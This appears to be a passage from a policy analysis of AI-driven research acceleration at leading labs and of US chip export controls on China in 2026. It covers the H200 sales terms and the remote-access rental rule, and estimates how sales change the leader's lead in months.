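The companies best placed to observe research feedback would also profit from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff wrote code without AI until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files.

Anthropic has since built an index of how much of its research AI does. It sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated it. The share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Outsiders cannot check these figures because, as Tadepalli notes, Anthropic did not publish the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

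Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest acceleration. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and staff spread the saved time over the rest, they would finish a fixed programme of work about 1.35 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests also showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a higher trend.

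*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's claim that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code need not mean proportionally more discoveries. The quality of research decisions is a closer measure of research progress. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. IFP describes a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and a very small comparison group of two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time.

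OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI both set this definition and measured whether the system met it. Help Net Security reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

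Spending is harder to inflate than a productivity estimate. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days that would be $150,000 a year, a little under half the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic. AI labour has therefore become a serious research expense, and a company with a tenth of the compute would struggle to provide as much of it per researcher to an equally large staff. But these figures don't measure how much the spending adds to OpenAI's research output.

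AI's research output looks more modest in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants have made 82 successive improvements, and training is now 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that a person needs about 16 hours to find a further 1% improvement, with most of that time spent on ideas that fail. AI agents had made only small contributions. METR tested six models, starting from a highly optimised version with few easy gains left, so the result may understate what agents can do on newer problems.

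These figures show that research feedback exists at two American companies, but they do not compare a leader with a follower. A Chinese developer that uses similar agents may be getting a similar boost.

### What reaches the follower, and what secrecy changes

The illustrative model's ratios of 32 and 100 are based on the assumption that no idea ever leaves the company that had it. A simple way to relax this assumption is to let the follower copy all the leader's software after a fixed delay. If λ/β = 0.5 and compute grows fivefold a year, software improves 2.2-fold a year before automation and fivefold a year after it.

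| Copying delay | Effective ratio before automation | Effective ratio after automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 15 | 22 |
| 12 months | 22 | 50 |
| 17 months or more | 32 | 100 |

Copying keeps the ratio far below 100, but the same delay leaves the follower further behind once research speeds up. With λ/β = 0.75, after automation, software would improve 125-fold per year, and a six-month delay alone would produce a ratio of more than 100. Secrecy widens the gap by lengthening the delay, more for some kinds of leak than for others.

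A laboratory can stop publishing its ideas overnight. If only the leader does so, ideas flow one way, because the leader can still read the follower's papers and study its open models. Complete secrecy would also require hiding that a breakthrough happened, since an announcement without technical detail could still help a follower. Epoch AI points to a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals put more effort into a problem once they know that somebody has solved it.

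Staff who leave a laboratory take knowledge with them, whatever its publication policy, but researchers move towards leading laboratories as well as away from them. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but also the many who leave universities for companies with more compute, and it notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A laboratory can limit the loss by telling each person only what they need to know, although this slows its own work. Automation might also limit the loss unintentionally, because a departing employee may understand fewer of the laboratory's methods if AI agents develop most of them.

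A leader that keeps its best model for internal use prevents rivals from distilling it or using it as a research assistant. Willison guesses that the jump in OpenAI's spending in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which would mean they had it more than a month before any customer. If such periods grow longer, the gap between what a company uses and what it sells could become large, as IFP warns.

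*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a second loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But a leader that withholds its models gives up that revenue, so its physical compute may grow more slowly. If it sells them and its revenue grows faster than the follower's, R rises.

Secrecy has the least effect on the exhaustion of easy gains. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, to illustrate their observation that AI has so far made only the easier improvements. Some gains have a hard limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. Progress also stalls if AI improves only one of two necessary steps. If each step accounts for half the cost, making one free only doubles overall efficiency.

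A leader with faster research reaches these limits first, and the follower can later find the same improvements independently. If software as a whole has a ceiling, the effective ratio therefore rises, peaks and falls back to the physical ratio of ten. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after full automation before reaching that ceiling. At the lower end, the leader's extra advantage might last only a few years.

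## Export control strategy under smooth and threshold returns

The United States loosened and then tightened its controls on AI chips in 2026. In January the Commerce Department opened a route for selling China a powerful older chip, Nvidia's H200. In November it restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips located outside China. The downside of the January decision and the benefit of the November one both depend on how capability rises with compute.

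### The H200 terms and what became of them

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), dated 15 January, put this into effect. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips already on sale in the United States, provided the exporter meets several conditions.

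The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen its own customers so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips remotely. Chinese-owned companies in other countries still face a presumption of refusal, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

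Few of the chips seem to have reached their buyers. In May, Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had not delivered any. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government was holding back purchases to keep investment focused on its own industry.

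Several large internet companies then each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company no longer shipped these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she did not explain why.

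### The rental rule

Renting grew out of a gap in the earlier controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia then bought large numbers of chips and served Chinese clients. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule always prohibited this.

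The new rule took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work count as one. The bureau decides licence applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such clients have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the supplier reports it.

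Another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Chinese companies cannot easily avoid the limit by using a middleman, because the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on a Chinese company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

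The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the limit is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A cluster running at 40% of that speed would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek's R1, and over 50 years to perform the number it estimates for Grok 4. So without a licence, the rule lets Chinese companies use enough computing power abroad for experiments, but not for a frontier training run.

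The rule may not survive in this form. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the bureau used to tell cloud companies that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity. The bureau also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

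### The price of a sale in months

If returns are log-linear and compute grows at a steady rate, each month of lag equals the same number of points on the metric, however advanced the models are. Each month of delay caused by export controls therefore adds the same amount to the gap, and anyone can calculate how many points of its lead a country gives up by allowing a chip sale.

At 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the lag formula gives about ten months for a compute ratio of ten and about seven for a ratio of five. Halving the ratio therefore costs the leader three months and, on any log-linear metric, 30% of its capability gap. For a sale of s chips to a country that already has F, with effective compute growing g-fold a year, the loss is

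lag lost = ln(1 + s/F) / ln g.

The leader's own stock cancels out, as long as the chips sold don't come from it. The table uses the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China and counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent, because the two have the same processing power, although the H200 has more memory.

| H200s sold | Increase in China's compute | Lag lost at 15-fold growth | Lag lost at fivefold growth |
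|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (the number waiting in Hong Kong) | 13% | 0.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 750,000 (ten buyers with 75,000 each) | 16% | 0.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 million | 43% | 1.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 4.6 million | 100% | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) write in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that a cap of half the American volume could still allow China two million chips. Even that many would shorten the American lead by less than two months if growth stays fast.

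The effect on one company can be larger than the national average. A laboratory that had 75,000 H100-equivalents and bought its full allowance of 75,000 H200s would double its compute and, on the same assumptions, gain three months. If that laboratory was already China's best, the sale would shorten the national lag by about three months.

The timing of exports also matters, because each additional chip is worth more to China when it has fewer. A million H200s shorten the leader's advantage by 0.9 months when China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, but by only 0.5 months when it has 8.8 million, the institute's forecast for 2027.

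### When returns flatten

If capability flattens as compute grows, a sale still shortens the leader's lead by the same number of months, but each month represents a smaller difference in capability. With the loss curve used earlier, refusing a sale that would cut the compute ratio from ten to five preserves 0.030 nats of the lead when the leader is at 10^24 operations. At 10^28 operations, it preserves 0.007 nats, about a quarter as much.

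A government that expected this would put more effort into helping its companies and agencies use AI. It would also prepare safeguards, because other countries would soon have models nearly as good. The rental rule seems to do little to slow adoption in China. Jia Zijian, founder of a Chinese education company, told AFP that firms building AI into their products had noticed minimal effects because very few of them train their own models (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Korea Times).

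Selling chips can still do harm when returns flatten. Heim views AI systems as virtual employees, with total compute setting the size of the workforce. On this view, a sale that cuts the compute ratio from ten to five halves the leader's advantage in numbers, even if both sides' models are equally good. Flattening returns therefore weaken the case for denying China one large training cluster much more than the case for limiting its total number of chips.

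### When a threshold lies ahead

With an absolute threshold, the value of a month's lead depends on the date. Suppose AI becomes able to find a certain class of software flaw, and defenders with the leader's model need eight months to repair the flaws. At a compute ratio of ten, they finish two months before the follower gets the same ability. At a ratio of five, the follower gets it almost a month before they finish. The sale that lowered the ratio shortened the lead by three months, as before, but here those months determine whether defenders finish the repairs in time.

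The sale would make much less difference if the repairs took four months, because the defenders would finish in time at either ratio, or if they took a year, because they would be late at either. Once the follower has the ability, later sales cannot affect how long the leader had it alone. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack about three months after AISI first reported a success, so the period of denial for that ability is already over.

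There may be many such thresholds. If one comes every year and the follower lags by ten months, the leader is the only one with the newest ability 85% of the time. With a lag of seven months, this falls to 59%. If thresholds come closer together than the lag, the leader always has at least one ability that the follower lacks, and the threshold argument becomes an argument about lag in general. A policy of denial until the danger has passed therefore works only if somebody can identify the ability in question and recognise when defences against it are ready.

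Relative thresholds have no such end point. In the random-number model that Jones compared with his Hex results, the side with ten times as much compute wins 91% of contests, and the side with five times as much wins 83%, regardless of how much compute the two sides have in total. Each sale therefore lowers the leader's chances for as long as the buyer's extra compute lasts.

### When AI speeds up research

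Research feedback increases the effect of a sale. In the illustrative model from the previous section, with λ/β = 0.5 and no exchange of ideas, automated research turns a compute ratio of R into an effective ratio of R². A sale that cuts R from ten to five then reduces the effective ratio from 100 to 25. At λ/β = 0.75, the effective ratio is R⁴, so the same sale reduces it from 10,000 to 625. Copying would make all these effective ratios much smaller.

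Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, another name for this feedback, as central to the American debate over technology controls. People who expect such self-improvement often conclude that the compute ratio matters most before AI takes over research, because an early advantage would compound.

The model supports that conclusion only if the feedback can sustain itself. Suppose controls hold the follower back for a year and then lapse. With λ/β = 0.5 and physical compute growing fivefold a year, the extra software lead gained that year then halves about every ten months, because the leader has moved on to harder problems while the follower still has easier ones to solve. At λ/β = 1 the extra lead never fades, and above 1 it grows. A short period of strict controls is therefore most valuable when software progress accelerates on its own. If the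 feedback is weaker, as METR's economists currently estimate (λ/β = 0.56), the controls have to stay in place for as long as the leader is meant to keep its advantage.

### Where the participants stand

Sullivan's 2022 aim of as large a lead as possible makes most sense if relative thresholds or research feedback dominate. It also makes some sense under log-linear returns, because losing a chip reduces China's capability more when it has fewer chips. But the last chips are likely to be the hardest to deny, since smugglers and middlemen earn more when supply is short.

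The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes selling H200s to China, arguing that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace them. This argument concerns F in the formula, and it applies under any view in which the compute ratio matters. If China would otherwise have few chips, American ones would increase its supply by a large proportion.

Phillips-Robins and Tan, writing for AI Frontiers, accept that the administration wants to sell chips to China and propose managing the compute ratio. They put the current American advantage between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest a target of about 8 or 9 to 1. The United States would sell only chips about as good as those China can already make in quantity. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, prefers a floor of 10 to 1, below which sales would stop. Lowering the ratio from 10 to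 1 to 8 to 1 would shorten the American lead by one month at 15-fold annual growth in compute. Under log-linear returns, holding the ratio at a fixed target would then keep the capability gap constant while allowing sales to grow.

Nobody knows the ratio well enough to regulate by it. If China had 1.6 million H100-equivalents and American cloud companies had 16 million, a target of 8 to 1 would permit the sale of 400,000 more. If China had 2.8 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, the ratio would already be below 6 to 1, and neither proposal would permit any sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge the problem, noting that the administration estimated Huawei's output in 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. They also warn that errors in a single yearly estimate would have lasting effects, because chips sold by mistake stay in use for years.

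Nvidia and the administration make a different argument, about dependence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a 2026 press release from the bureau that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that such sales could slow China's push for its own chips. This argument requires that China buy the chips and invest less in alternatives as a result, but it does not depend on a particular returns curve.

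Events in 2026 count against that premise. Beijing held back the purchases to protect its own industry, so the sales could do little to slow that industry. Chinese companies themselves would have liked to buy. In Pak's (2026) broadcast *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia's chips.

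If the meek-models argument of Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also holds for reinforcement learning, restricting compute can only delay the spread of a given capability, though the delay can be valuable if someone uses the extra time.

### China's own chips

Chinese self-sufficiency limits what any of these policies can achieve. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the November rule will slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leaves Chinese chipmakers with the whole home market. According to The Korea Times, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training the next Qwen models on its own chips.

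Production is still a long way behind. Hindustan Times reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of AI memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But like TrendForce's forecast, this is a market share, which would also reach 90% if Chinese factories made no more chips than in 2025 and imports fell by 93%.

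Refusing to sell could nevertheless backfire if it speeds up Chinese production. Suppose that continuing sales would make China's compute 43% larger, as 2 million H200s would now, but that refusing them would make its compute grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. The faster growth would make up for the missing chips in about two and a half years, or in seven if growth rose only to twofold. Someone who expects a decisive threshold in 2028 can accept this and still favour denial, but denial is much harder to justify for someone who expects a contest lasting decades. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends that Washington combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation.

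The table matches each view of returns with the policy it supports. The matches are only rough, because few people who hold these positions say which returns curve they assume.

| Assumption | Policy it favours | Closest position | Cost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear returns | Hold a target ratio and price each sale in months | Phillips-Robins and Tan; Moolenaar | The months sold turn out to be the ones defenders needed before a threshold |
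| Flattening returns | Rely less on denial; invest in adoption, safeguards and total capacity | Gundlach and colleagues | China keeps the chips for years while the capability gap still matters |
| An absolute threshold ahead | Deny chips until defences are ready, then relax | Anthropic, without the later relaxation | Lost sales, retaliation and faster Chinese chipmaking in return for a few months |
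| Relative thresholds | Keep the ratio as large as possible | Sullivan; the Council on Foreign Relations on H200s | The same costs, with no date at which they end |
| Self-sustaining research feedback | Apply the strictest controls before AI takes over research | Anthropic | The extra lead fades once controls weaken |
| Sales slow Chinese chipmaking, whatever the curve | Sell older chips to keep China dependent | Nvidia and the administration | China gains compute and builds its own chips anyway |

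### Policies that survive a wrong guess

Since the evidence does not settle which row is right, a policy that does tolerably well in several rows is better than one that is ideal in only one. A government can end a refusal to sell at any time, but chips already sold stay in use for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 controls. This favours waiting to sell while the returns are unclear. However, any Chinese factory that opens in response to a refusal will not close when sales resume, which weakens the case for waiting.

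Licensed renting is easier to reverse than a sale. The November rule provides for case-by-case licences, so the bureau could let Chinese companies rent a limited amount of compute, see who was using it, and withdraw permission if a threshold came near or research feedback strengthened. If returns are flattening, this would preserve much of the revenue. However, rented chips tend to be newer and to sit in larger clusters than the ones China can buy, so each may shorten the lag by more than an H200 would. Chinese companies would also have a strong reason to keep moving to domestic chips, because they would know their access could end.

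Defences against distillation also do well under most assumptions, and they may matter more than the whole H200 trade. If distillation cuts an effective ratio of 16 to four, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, it shortens China's lag by about six months at 15-fold growth. Selling 2 million H200s would shorten it by 1.6 months. The distillation estimate probably includes other Chinese advantages, but it would have to be almost four times too high for the two effects to be equal. Blocking distillation also doesn't take revenue away from chipmakers or give China a new reason to build factories.

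The largest possible lead protects best against thresholds and feedback, but whether it is worth pursuing depends on what it costs. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. If she is right, denying China the chips costs little for now, and some of them will go to American companies instead. Two million more H100-equivalents for American cloud companies would lengthen the lag by another half a month.

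China can also retaliate. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rental rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November. Beijing could also restrict rare earths again. The harm from retaliation is the same whichever returns curve is right, so it counts most heavily against strict controls where a longer lag brings the least benefit.

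### The rental rule as an experiment

A sudden loss of rented compute would be a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor sharply enough for them to see its effects. If China lost all its rented compute, its total would fall from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 3.6 million. Under the lag formula, its lag would increase by 1.1 months at 15-fold growth. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a third of the compute Chinese laboratories can use for frontier training, and losing that third would add 1.8 months. At fivefold growth, the two increases would be 1.8 and 3.0 months.

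Changes of that size would be hard to see in Epoch AI's measured lag, which has ranged from 4 to 14 months. A single strong or weak Chinese release could hide the whole predicted effect.

Even a clear increase in the lag would not reveal the shape of the returns curve, because the lag does not depend on that shape. It would show that compute matters, but not how much capability each month of lag represents. To learn that, researchers would need to track several metrics at once. Under flattening returns, the gap on ordinary benchmarks should shrink even as the lag grows. If thresholds matter most, Chinese models might keep failing tests such as AISI's hardened network while staying close to American models elsewhere. Research feedback would keep widening the gap after the compute ratio stopped changing.

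Chip tracking, like the stronger defences against distillation, should lengthen the lag, because it makes smuggling harder. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, Hindustan Times reports. A longer lag in 2027 could therefore come from the rental rule, the distillation defences or the tracking.

Other developments could hide the effect of the rule. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, they would replace more than half of the lost rented compute. The exemption for recommendation systems might also let a company move such a system from its own chips to rented ones and use the freed chips to train language models. Existing rentals may continue until 17 February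 2027, and models released in the following months will still depend heavily on compute used before that date.

A comparison within China could remove some of these problems. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu lack stockpiles like those of the large conglomerates, so the rule should hit them harder. If compute matters as much as the lag formula implies, they should fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance as well as American laboratories. But the smaller companies are also unprofitable and need frequent releases to raise money, so a shortage of funds or departing staff could produce the same pattern. Anthropic has accused three of the four of distilling its models, so the new defences may also hurt them more.

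An unchanged lag could be more informative than a longer one. Better distillation defences, less smuggling, scarcer funding and staff losses should all lengthen the lag, so they could not explain why it stayed at six or seven months. Researchers would first have to establish that Chinese training compute had fallen, for instance from the size of published models and the amount of text used to train them. Otherwise, a steady lag might mean only that Chinese companies had found other chips.
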